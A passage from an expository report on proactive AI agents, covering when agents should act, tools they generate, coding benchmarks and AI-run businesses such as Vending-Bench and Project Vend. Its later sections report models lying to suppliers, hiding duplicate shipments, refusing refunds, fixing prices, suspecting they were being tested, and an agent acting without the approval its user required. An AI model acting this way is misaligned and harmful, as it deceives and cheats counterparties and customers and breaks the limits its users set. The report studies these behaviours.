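An agent can also ask first. Suppose asking about the ticket is worth 0.8 if the need is real, slightly less than changing it without asking, and −0.2 if it isn't, because the question is a distraction. With the expensive ticket, the agent should do nothing if the probability of a need is below 0.2, ask if it is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and act only above that. The threshold for acting rises from 0.75 to about 0.93 because asking is a safer alternative. With the flexible ticket and the same values for asking, asking is never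 the best choice. The agent should do nothing below 0.2 and change the ticket above it.

Timing can matter as much as probability. Horvitz found that people spent longer reading long messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when a message was long. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month trial in which a coding assistant learned from programmers' reactions how long to delay its suggestions. Programmers accepted 18.6% of the suggestions, up from 4.9%.

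*PRISM* (2026), which builds on the rule, estimates both whether the user needs help and whether the user would accept it. The threshold for acceptance depends on how serious false alarms and missed needs would be, and it rises when a need looks unlikely. To save computing power, PRISM reasons at length only about cases close to the threshold.

### What the threshold leaves out

Horvitz's rule compares acting now with not acting, but an agent that waits can still act later, when it may have more information. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that the conference has moved, and the organisers will confirm the date tomorrow. Changing the expensive ticket today has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8, minus any loss from the delay, because the agent will then change the ticket only if the conference has moved. Waiting is probably better,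 even though 80% is above the threshold for acting. Tang and colleagues include the option of acting later in the value of silence.

They also add two limits that no expected benefit can override. The agent must have verified permission for that kind of action, and the probability of a severe loss must stay below a fixed bound. Under the threshold alone, a large enough gain could justify an action the user had forbidden, or many small gains could outweigh a rare severe loss. A user who accepts ten suggested calendar changes has not authorised the agent to make an eleventh without asking.

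Horvitz counted only value to the user, so his calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose an agent reserves the last appointment at a clinic because its user might need it. The user can cancel easily, so the threshold is 0.2, as with the flexible ticket. But the reservation makes another patient wait, a harm of, say, 0.5, whether or not the user needs the appointment. Adding this harm to C and subtracting it from G raises the threshold from 0.2 to (0.25 + 0.5) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.6.

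The chance of a serious mistake also grows with the number of actions. An agent with a 1% chance of one per action has about a 63% chance of making at least one in a hundred actions, if the mistakes are independent. A mistake can become harder to undo when later actions depend on it. If the agent wrongly changes the ticket and then moves the hotel booking and a dinner with a colleague to match, she can no longer undo the error just by changing the ticket back.

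The tenth question of the day is more annoying than the first. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests agents that can ask only a fixed number of questions and must then proceed without asking. Proceeding without asking is a reasonable way to settle minor details of a task, but it would be a poor way to decide on a large payment.

Finally, an agent that follows the rule gets uneven feedback on its judgment. As Tang and colleagues explain, it receives feedback when a user rejects its help, but when it stays silent it may never receive any sign that the user needed help. If the agent measures success by acceptance, it will come to favour moments when people readily say yes and may overlook people who would benefit more.

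### How far to go before asking

An agent can also act on part of a need. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* distinguishes three levels of *intervention depth*, which is how far an agent goes before asking. An agent that *prepares* gathers material without showing it to the user or changing anything, one that *suggests* presents something for the user to review, and one that *executes* acts without further confirmation. With the train ticket, the agent would prepare by looking up later trains, suggest by showing the user a list of them, and execute by changing the booking.

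Each depth of action has its own threshold because each has different downsides. If looking up trains uses 0.02 worth of computing and a ready list would be worth 0.3, the agent should look up trains whenever the chance that the user will need the list is above about 7%. The agent can therefore prepare for a ticket change even when it is far too unsure to make the change.

The right depth also varies with the task. A programmer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the product itself. Tang and colleagues caution against simply ranking the levels from less to more intrusive. A suggestion leaves the user in control, but it can steer them towards whatever option the agent presents.

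### Using idle time

Preparation inconveniences the user least when the user is doing something else. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that works in the pauses between a user's messages.

In the main example, a user asks for a project review at ten the next morning. After scheduling the review, ProAct uses the conversation and its stored notes to predict what the user may want next, and discards predictions with confidence below 0.6. It scores the rest from 0 to 100 on relevance, how much information it still lacks, how much new information a search would add, and urgency. It searches for material only for predictions that average at least 60. An outline for the review slides scores 90 and a summary of project risks scores 83, so ProAct prepares both. It postpones a checklist for the agenda, which scores 54.

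ProAct then decides whether to send the result immediately, hold it for a later reply, or store it without mentioning it. It estimates, in points, how valuable the result is and how disruptive the interruption would be. A result qualifies for immediate delivery if its value score minus its disruption score is greater than −10. This standard is looser than Horvitz's, because ProAct can interrupt a user even when it estimates that the disruption slightly outweighs the value. If several results qualify, it sends only the best one.

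Hu and colleagues tested ProAct on 200 invented scenarios, with one language model playing the user and another checking the answers. With ProAct, the simulated user had to ask an average of 8.1 questions per scenario, compared with 9.1 when the assistant only answered requests. The share of unsupported claims fell from 13.2% to 9.5%. ProAct used an extra 112,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes, often parts of words) per scenario to achieve this.

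ProAct's benefit came from predicting needs. A version that searched during idle time without predicting them used 70,000 extra tokens and saved the user only about a tenth of a question. Hu and colleagues also tried a decision procedure adapted from Lu and colleagues' earlier work, *Proactive Agent*. The procedure proposed something on about 70% of turns but anticipated only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, while ProAct anticipated 703.

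Hu and colleagues wrote the scenarios so that some needs follow naturally from others, which favours prediction. For example, a user who learns that an employer matches pension contributions will later ask how to enrol. Even so, preparation sometimes led to worse results. In a scenario about a museum's conservation work, the ordinary assistant met all 14 of the user's needs, while ProAct met only seven. ProAct had anticipated some of the later questions, but the extra material diverted the conversation from the rest.

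### Testing agents over several days

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* sets three objectives for an agent, because a single conversation cannot show whether it chooses good moments to work or respects the limits its user has set. *Task capability* means anticipating relevant needs and doing the work correctly. *Temporal allocation* means doing the work when computing power is free and in time for the user to benefit. *Trust* is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it.

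Proactivity-Gym is a test built around these objectives. Its ten scenarios, on subjects such as travel, research and shopping, each cover seven to ten simulated days. A language model plays the user, but fixed rules determine what the user approves, so an agent cannot gain permission by persuading the model. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much work they want to delegate.

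In one scenario, a user called Jordan asks whether a computer monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. The next morning Jordan has only 20 minutes free, too little to discuss both the purchase and the warranty. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add a warranty within 30 days, so the agent should deal with the purchase and say that the warranty can wait. The scenario has three versions of Jordan, one who lets the agent spend the £160 and two who want to approve the purchase first.

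The researchers ran nine models in up to three harnesses each, 23 combinations in all. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for task capability, 65.1 out of 100, but it handled timing correctly in only 51.7% of runs and chose the depth the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. Every other model averaged below 20% on timing. The models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Setting it to the maximum for GPT 5.6 Sol raised its task score from 50 to 59 but barely improved its choice of depth.

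The timing scores probably make the agents look worse than they were. To pass, an agent had to turn to the urgent task and explicitly postpone the other one. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. Some may have had the right priorities without saying so. The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 41% on timing in Claude Code and 62% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal agents.

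Agents' task capability correlated only weakly with their timing (0.31) and their choice of the right depth (0.34), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A developer who improves an agent's work therefore cannot assume that the agent will also become better at stopping at the right time.

When the user had authorised them to act, agents failed to make a valid attempt in 77% of cases. In the HALO test, by contrast, most of the rejected help came too early or went too far. How cautious an agent is may depend on the test and the harness as well as on the model.

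### What happens to trust

The researchers also had two language models rate how far a user would trust each agent. The models' ratings, which differed from people's responses, correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) and only weakly with whether the agent had kept to the user's preferred depth (0.23).

Thirty students and professionals familiar with language models read 14 scenarios and imagined themselves as the user. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent asks first on the second day, but on the fourth day it adds a session without asking and then tells the user. The slot is free and the details are correct.

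In scenarios of this kind, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's preferred depth then departed from it. When an agent went back to respecting it, trust rose by only 1.27 points. After a sequence of good, bad and good behaviour, trust stood at 3.43, compared with 4.43 at the start, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate. One participant said there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

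These averages include agents that asked for approval when the user had told them to go ahead, and one participant stopped trusting an agent for doing this. But acting without required approval seems to be the more serious fault. When the user required approval, participants in 68.3% of comparisons chose an agent that asked first but left out some details over an otherwise flawless agent that did not ask. When the user had delegated the work, only 15% preferred the agent that went ahead without asking but left out details.

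Participants applied the user's rule even when they would have wanted something else for themselves. They chose the agent that followed the rule in 90.6% of comparisons when their own preference differed from it, and in 85.7% when their preference matched it. They seem to have objected more to the agent ignoring an instruction than to what it did.

Respondents were much more forgiving about quality when the timing was good. Correct help that competed with the user's current work was acceptable in only 26.7% of responses, while help that the agent prepared overnight was acceptable in 97.8%, even if it needed correcting in the morning. These are opinions about imaginary users, and people might react differently if an agent had moved their own appointments or spent their own money.

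If real users react in the same way, Horvitz's threshold is often too low for an agent that acts without permission. The user loses trust even when the need was real and the work was correct, and undoing the action does not restore that trust. Like the harm to the other patient at the clinic, this loss makes a mistake worse and a success less valuable.

### Assistants on sale in late 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT has moved away from unprompted help and towards tasks that users set up. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that researched subjects for users without a specific request. It worked overnight, using past conversations and feedback, as well as email and calendar if the user allowed it, and presented its findings in the morning. Someone who had asked about gardening in the city might receive advice on which tomatoes to grow.

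In June 2026 OpenAI replaced Pulse with scheduled tasks, giving users 14 days' notice, as 9to5Mac reported. OpenAI wrote on its *ChatGPT Pulse* help page that proactive features had been most useful when they were personalised, led to action and let users steer them. Users can still get a daily list of suggestions based on their past chats and emails, but they have to ask for it.

According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can run at a set time, watch for a change such as a parcel delivery, or respond to an event such as a new email. If a task needs to send a message or change outside data, it may pause until the user approves. ChatGPT decides whether a change is worth a notification, but the user has already chosen what it should watch. By Tang and colleagues' definition, most of this is automation set up in advance, and only the decision about when to notify the user is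 slightly proactive.

One exception is that when a user connects a financial account, ChatGPT may create a weekly update on the user's finances without being asked. This appears to be a standard feature that OpenAI chose for everyone who connects an account, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT inferred a particular person's need.

Coding agents were at a similar stage in May 2026, when Bui and Evangelopoulos compared five of them. Four ran on schedules or in response to events, and one ran only on request. None had public documentation showing that it took into account how much an interruption would disrupt a programmer, or that it could hold back something it had found. The agents may still have had these abilities, because public documentation may not cover everything a product does.

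The user still makes the final decision on purchases. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, lets a user's personal agent, called a dot, find a product or hotel and pay for it. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) specify that the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

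## How a machine creates a service

An agent that has decided to act on a need can select an existing service, combine several, or generate a new one. For the woman with the flickering kitchen light, it could select a service by finding an electrician in a directory. It could combine services by linking the directory to her calendar and to the electricians' booking systems, so that she can arrange a visit with one message. It could generate a service by writing a small program that logs when the light flickers and which appliances are on at the time, which might help the electrician find the fault.

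Selection can be all a person needs, but it does not count as the fourth of the five steps because it creates nothing new. A combination counts if people can use it as a service in its own right.

### Combining existing services

In the 2000s many researchers tried to get programs to combine web services automatically. Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila had described the goal in *The Semantic Web* (2001). Websites would publish information in a form that programs could interpret, and software agents would use it to handle tasks such as scheduling a parent's physiotherapy appointments around two people's diaries.

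Suppose four websites offer services to programs, and each publishes a description of what its service takes in and what it returns.

| Service | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | postcode | map coordinates |
| Find | map coordinates, trade | a nearby tradesperson |
| Diary | tradesperson, date | a free appointment |
| Book | appointment, customer's name | a booking |

The agent has the woman's name and postcode, the date she prefers and the trade she needs, and its goal is a booking. A planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a goal, can work backwards from that booking. Only Book returns a booking, and it needs an appointment. Diary returns appointments but needs a tradesperson. Find returns a tradesperson but needs map coordinates, which Locate can get from the postcode. The agent already has the postcode and the other inputs, so it runs Locate, Find,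 Diary and Book in that order.

Real services needed fuller descriptions. If Find returns an "electrical contractor" and Diary accepts only a "tradesperson", the planner can't connect them unless a shared vocabulary, or ontology, defines every electrical contractor as a tradesperson. Book's description must also specify that it works only while the appointment is free and that it commits the customer to a visit. OWL-S, a language that researchers proposed in 2004 for describing web services, could express all of this.

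Few sites supplied such descriptions. Site owners had to learn a difficult notation, write the description and revise it whenever the service changed. This work would be useful only if many other sites did the same and people had agents that could use the results. Some owners also had a reason to refuse, since advertisements have no effect on a program that compares prices. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public web service directory that required much simpler descriptions, and they closed it in January 2006.

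Language models avoid much of this problem because they can read the instructions that sites publish for human programmers, then write code to connect the services. They are somewhat less reliable, because a model might misread the instructions and enter a date where a service expects a price. A planner with correct descriptions would never make that mistake. Combining services also cannot provide something that none of them offers. If no site publishes electricians' free appointments, the planner gets no further than Find. An agent that writes software could build the missing part, perhaps a program that emails electricians and collects their replies.

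### Poppins: from a screenshot to a tool

A coding agent normally builds what someone describes to it. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead infers what a person is trying to achieve at that moment, then uses the inferred goal both to guide a language model and to judge its output. Each inferred goal, called a just-in-time objective, has a name, a description of a sentence or two, and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance.

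Poppins, a browser extension, uses these objectives to make software. In the paper's main example, an imaginary researcher called Mary is drawing a diagram of a computer system. When she clicks a button, Poppins captures the page on her screen. A model that can read images assesses the kind of work, how far along it is, who the audience might be and how Mary might react to help. It then infers several objectives, and Poppins takes the one with the highest weight, which is to show the system clearly in a picture.

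The model then writes several tool designs, specifying each tool's inputs and outputs and how Mary would use it. One is a drag-and-drop diagram builder, and another is a gallery of templates. A smaller model from a different company scores the designs against the objective and gives the diagram builder the highest score. A more capable model writes the code for that design only, because writing several complete programs and choosing the best would have cost too much. Poppins then has a model check the program for bugs, ease of use and fit with the objective, and revises it. The diagram builder appears beside Mary's work a few minutes after her click.

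Poppins therefore does some of the observing, most of the inferring and nearly all of the creating. Mary decides when to act by clicking the button, and can change the objective or the design.

### What the three studies found

In the first study, 14 people captured pages from their browsers over three days, and a script picked five of each person's pages that seemed suitable for AI help. In the second, 205 online participants each uploaded two screenshots of moments when they might want help. Both groups rated the inferred objectives on a scale from −3 to 3. They also chose between outputs that the model produced from the same screenshot with and without an objective. The outputs included tool designs, written feedback and suggestions of what kind of expert could help.

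| Result | 14 participants | 205 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of objectives, mean | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Usefulness of objectives, mean | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Objectives that participants called accurate or very accurate | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Win rate, suggested experts | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Win rate, tool designs | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Win rate, written feedback | 71.4% | 66.1% |

These are good results for a system that sees a single screenshot. But participants in the larger study first picked the most important goal for their task, and the model worked from their choice. Its 66.3% win rate therefore measures how well the model designs a tool once a person has confirmed the goal. Participants chose the goal with the highest weight, which Poppins would have used by default, in only 42.9% of cases. They wrote their own goal in 2.2% of cases, though Lam and colleagues point out that picking from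 a list takes less effort.

People in the first two studies judged descriptions of tools. In the third study, 17 people, including the original 14, tried working tools on their own writing. In an hour-long session, they used an ordinary chat assistant, then a version of Poppins that gives written feedback from simulated experts, and finally, for about ten minutes, a tool that Poppins had built. A science fiction writer got a program that tracks a character's emotions. A bioengineering student got one that generates laboratory protocols, found it very helpful, and said, "I would never think of this tool." A machine would have to find this sort of need for itself, because the student could not have asked for the tool.

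On the whole, the tools did about as well as the chat assistant. Ten of the 17 participants rated the tools' quality as good or very good, compared with 11 for chat and 15 for the written feedback. Eleven participants preferred the version of Poppins with written feedback, and six preferred the version with tools. Only the written feedback was rated significantly higher in quality than chat, although the paper's abstract reports that result for the tools.

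Ten minutes on a researcher's computer can't show whether anyone would still use a tool a week later, though one participant wanted to recreate theirs for later use. Some tools had buttons that did nothing, but Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the code, and newer models would probably do better.

### Should software be disposable?

Bernstein (2026), one of the researchers behind Poppins, expects tools like these to replace much ordinary software. *The Interface of Theseus* argues that designers make one fixed interface for everybody because each one takes so much effort to build. Once software takes almost no effort to build, a system could make a just-in-time interface for a single task and throw it away afterwards. Someone choosing a laptop might get a page that compares the models on their shortlist, then a simulation of how a favourite game would run on each.

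Bernstein considers the objection that people like to know where things are. Microsoft once gave its Office programs menus that adapted to each user, and dropped them after users complained that they were unpredictable. A disposable interface makes this problem worse because nobody has time to get used to it. Bernstein replies that people will put up with a lot if software is useful enough, as they did with the file-sharing program Napster, which was very confusing. But Napster's interface stayed the same from day to day, so people could learn their way around it.

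Disposable tools seem most useful for occasional tasks like buying a laptop, which people do too rarely to form habits around a particular tool. A tool that lasts an afternoon also needs little upkeep. But someone who does their accounts every month needs to return to the same program, with last month's figures still in it.

### A-JIT: software that fills its own gaps

In *A-JIT*, Marron and Barr (2026) propose software that stays in place but adds to itself as people use it. An A-JIT application contains an agent that monitors how the program runs. The programmer can leave a function unwritten and mark the gap as a "hole", specifying its inputs, its outputs and any conditions the result must meet.

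In one example, a weather program needs to convert American forecasts to metric units, but nobody has written the conversion. When the program reaches the missing code, it looks for a stored example with the same input. If there isn't one, an agent works out the answer for that forecast alone, turning 58–80°F into 14–27°C. Once the agent has collected enough answers, it writes a general function that fits them. Automatic checks reject answers that break the stated conditions, such as one with the high and low temperatures reversed. They would not catch a temperature that was slightly wrong but plausible, and the agent might then write its function to fit the mistake.

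The more ambitious version needs little or no work from a programmer. At a help desk, staff might deal with many requests by copying details from one system to another. The agent would record these steps, identify a common routine and build a tool to carry it out. Similar routines often differ in places, so the agent would leave gaps where they differ and write functions to fill them. It could run these functions alongside the staff's own work to check that the results match, then let the staff approve or reject the tool.

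This version is only a proposal. Marron and Barr have published the programming language that A-JIT depends on, but they report no trial at a help desk or anywhere else, and they acknowledge that sorting routines into groups is difficult. A routine can also be common without meeting a need. If staff spend an hour a day copying figures into a report that nobody reads, an agent that learns from their behaviour will build a faster way to produce the report.

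### How good generated software is now

Agents can now build very large programs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen, and drivers for the disk and network.

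Agents also do well on smaller jobs when they have a clear description of what to build. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a benchmark based on 65 changes that the company's engineers had already made to its software. For each change, agents received the old code and a description of the change, and hidden tests checked whether their versions worked. The best agent, Snowflake's own, passed the tests for 62 of the 65 changes in at least one of three attempts.

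Scores are lower when agents have to work out some of the requirements themselves. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change to it. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, and each task took over 40 hours to write. An agent earns points for meeting criteria but gets zero for the task if it fails an essential one. Many of the criteria are things that a competent programmer would do without being told. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug occurs in neighbouring code, the agent should fix both.

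Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% in October 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Agents can earn partial credit, so a score of 49.1% does not mean maintainers would accept about half of Fable's work.

Cognition concludes that models follow detailed specifications very well but struggle to infer what users intend and to foresee the long-term effects of a change. The blogger thezvi similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. These problems arise when instructions are incomplete, and an agent that creates a service nobody requested has no instructions for it at all.

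An agent working alone also has to recognise when its own work is poor. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects, people judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 16.1% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier. When the researchers tried AI judges instead, the judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at almost three times the true figure. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. A judge could find the flaws only by opening and inspecting the model.

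The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to stop after their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias could launch a mediocre service and judge that it needs no improvement.

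### Choosing what to build

None of these tests has the agent choose what to build, and even a well-made program can be useless. One informal experiment did leave that choice to the agent. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a professor of entrepreneurship told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the professor's time a month. This was a mandate in the full sense, because the professor specified a profit but no product.

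Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a newsletter telling equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and compiled records of what equipment the cities already owned, how old it was and what they had paid for it. It also proposed prices and a marketing plan. The professor would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

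The professor then asked for a demonstration version and stopped the experiment there, worried that the business might take people's money without giving them good value. So nobody knows whether any sales rep would pay for Prebid Brief, or would sell more by reading it. The experiment does show that a model can start with a bare instruction, identify a plausible need and produce a first version of a product. That goes further than Luna, which began with a shop.

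Fable's judgment was less reliable in another of the professor's experiments. The professor asked it to turn W. H. Auden's notoriously hard 1941 literature course into something fun, and it made an accurate but joyless website with tests. When the professor complained, it made a children's game about ringing bells. It fixed each problem in minutes but noticed none of them itself. A public service might have nobody to point out such problems, and customers who find it dull may just leave.

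### From code to a service

A program becomes a service only when other people can find, use and rely on it. One Useful Thing reports that the infrastructure for running Prebid Brief did not yet exist, although Fable seemed to assume it would be easy to create.

Hosting, which means running the program on a computer that stays online, is now mostly a technical job. An agent with the right passwords can rent a server, install the program and restart it after a crash. Much of this work is combination, in the sense used earlier, because the agent connects its new code to other companies' services for storage, email and payment.

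Opening the accounts with those companies is harder to leave to a machine. Someone has to accept the terms and supply a payment card, and a company that processes card payments will usually want to verify who owns the business. An agent can fill in the forms, but it needs a real person or a registered company to name on them. Maxwell designed StorJ around bitcoin partly to avoid this. Prebid Brief would have needed a real person before it had any customers. Fable asked for permission to send public-records requests to local governments, and those requests would have gone out on behalf of the professor.

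Maintenance suits agents better, though there would be a lot of it. If each of the 201 local governments redesigned its website once every two years, Prebid Brief would have to adapt to about two new designs a week. An agent can probably repair most of these breakages if it notices them. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that keeps running while missing every project in a county will only make the newsletter slightly shorter, and the agent may need a customer to tell it that something is wrong.

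An agent can handle routine customer support, such as answering questions, correcting a listing and issuing small refunds within a limit its operator sets. It is less clear what it should do for a sales rep who wants compensation after spending a week pursuing a project the city had already cancelled. The operator would probably have to decide, and would need to know enough about the business to decide well. The professor thought a few hours of human work a week could fill the gaps in Fable's abilities. That is many times the 20 minutes a month in the original instruction.

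## How AI agents fare at running a business

Prebid Brief never opened, so it provides no evidence of how an agent copes in the months after a launch. To keep a service running, the agent has to reorder stock before it runs out, charge more than the goods cost, make sure somebody is there to open the door, and get the right permits. Little of this is hard on any one day, but it gets harder over months because the agent has to remember what it ordered, promised and decided weeks earlier. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a paper on this problem, cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that this kind of long-term coherence is what agents lack.

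When a company announces that an agent runs a business, people may still make many of the decisions. It helps to know who chose the line of business, who approved the spending, and who stepped in when something went wrong.

### Simulated businesses

The paper's test puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The work is simple, so failure is more likely to come from lost coherence than from a lack of skill. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends if the agent fails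 to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs chose the business and the location, but the agent controls all the spending and nobody steps in.

By September 2026, the best models were making a lot of simulated money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance at the end of the simulated year, $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182 and the newer Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Some progress has been very fast. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money and finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537.

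The balances don't include the fees for running the model, which are $810 per simulated year for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting those fees cuts Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to its score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models in November 2026, came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report. Fable suspected throughout that it was taking a test. It recalled from the paper about the benchmark that every product had a set price elasticity, a number for how strongly sales respond to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since Andon Labs does build dishonest suppliers and awkward customers into the simulation, but doubting that suppliers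 exist would hurt a real shop too.

### Profit and honesty

The profits don't show whether an agent ran its business lawfully. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about 0.79 and quoted the results to a new supplier as the real prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still made the most money, so an agent does not need to cheat to do well on this test.

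Some agents also tried to fix prices. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. Inc. Russia describes a game from July 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

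In the United States, competing shopkeepers who agree on minimum prices are breaking the law. In the simulation, management accepted complaints but never acted on them. The models also knew they were in a simulation, which makes their conduct harder to interpret. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argued that this was no reason to dismiss the results, because people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

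### Harder simulations

A vending machine is a small business with quick feedback. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes a more demanding test, CEO-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University. An agent runs an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied its customers are and must infer this from cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. It pays costs immediately, but the benefits of a good decision may take weeks to appear.

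Most of the models went bankrupt. A simple program with no AI did better than nearly all of them, helped by fixed rules that kept it from changing strategy after a bad week.

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, found a similar weakness in November 2025 with Mini Amusement Parks, a simulator modelled on the computer game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that people ran their parks several times better than the leading language-model agents. That result is a year old, and the models have improved a lot since. But an agent's bank balance is easier to judge when it is compared with the results of people or a simple set of rules.

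All of these simulations leave out much of what makes a business hard to operate. Demand for what the business sells is already established. In the vending simulation, goods move from the storeroom to the machine on command, and nobody has to turn up for work, prove who owns the company or apply for a permit. A supplier who catches the agent lying also cannot sue.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with a real shop in early 2025. They put a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop under the name Claudius. The two companies chose the kind of business, although they told Claudius it could sell more than snacks and drinks. Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and how much to charge. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

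Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone requested a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. Anthropic reported that it was a poor shopkeeper in other ways. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a refrigerator where employees could get it free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

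The biggest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius bought a stock of them and sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, so a 25% employee discount made little sense, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

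From 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not fully explain why this began or how Claudius recovered.

### Better tools and a manager

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced the older model. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, a proper web browser, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It could collect payment before placing an order, but it still could not pay suppliers itself because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase.

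One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. In the first phase, it had quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates. Prices now went up and waiting times got longer, but both were realistic. By the end of this phase, the business had few loss-making weeks and had expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks the business may have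 made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash tended to overlook the same things Claudius did.

Another addition, an agent that designed and ordered custom clothing, worked better. Its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, and many of its products made a decent profit.

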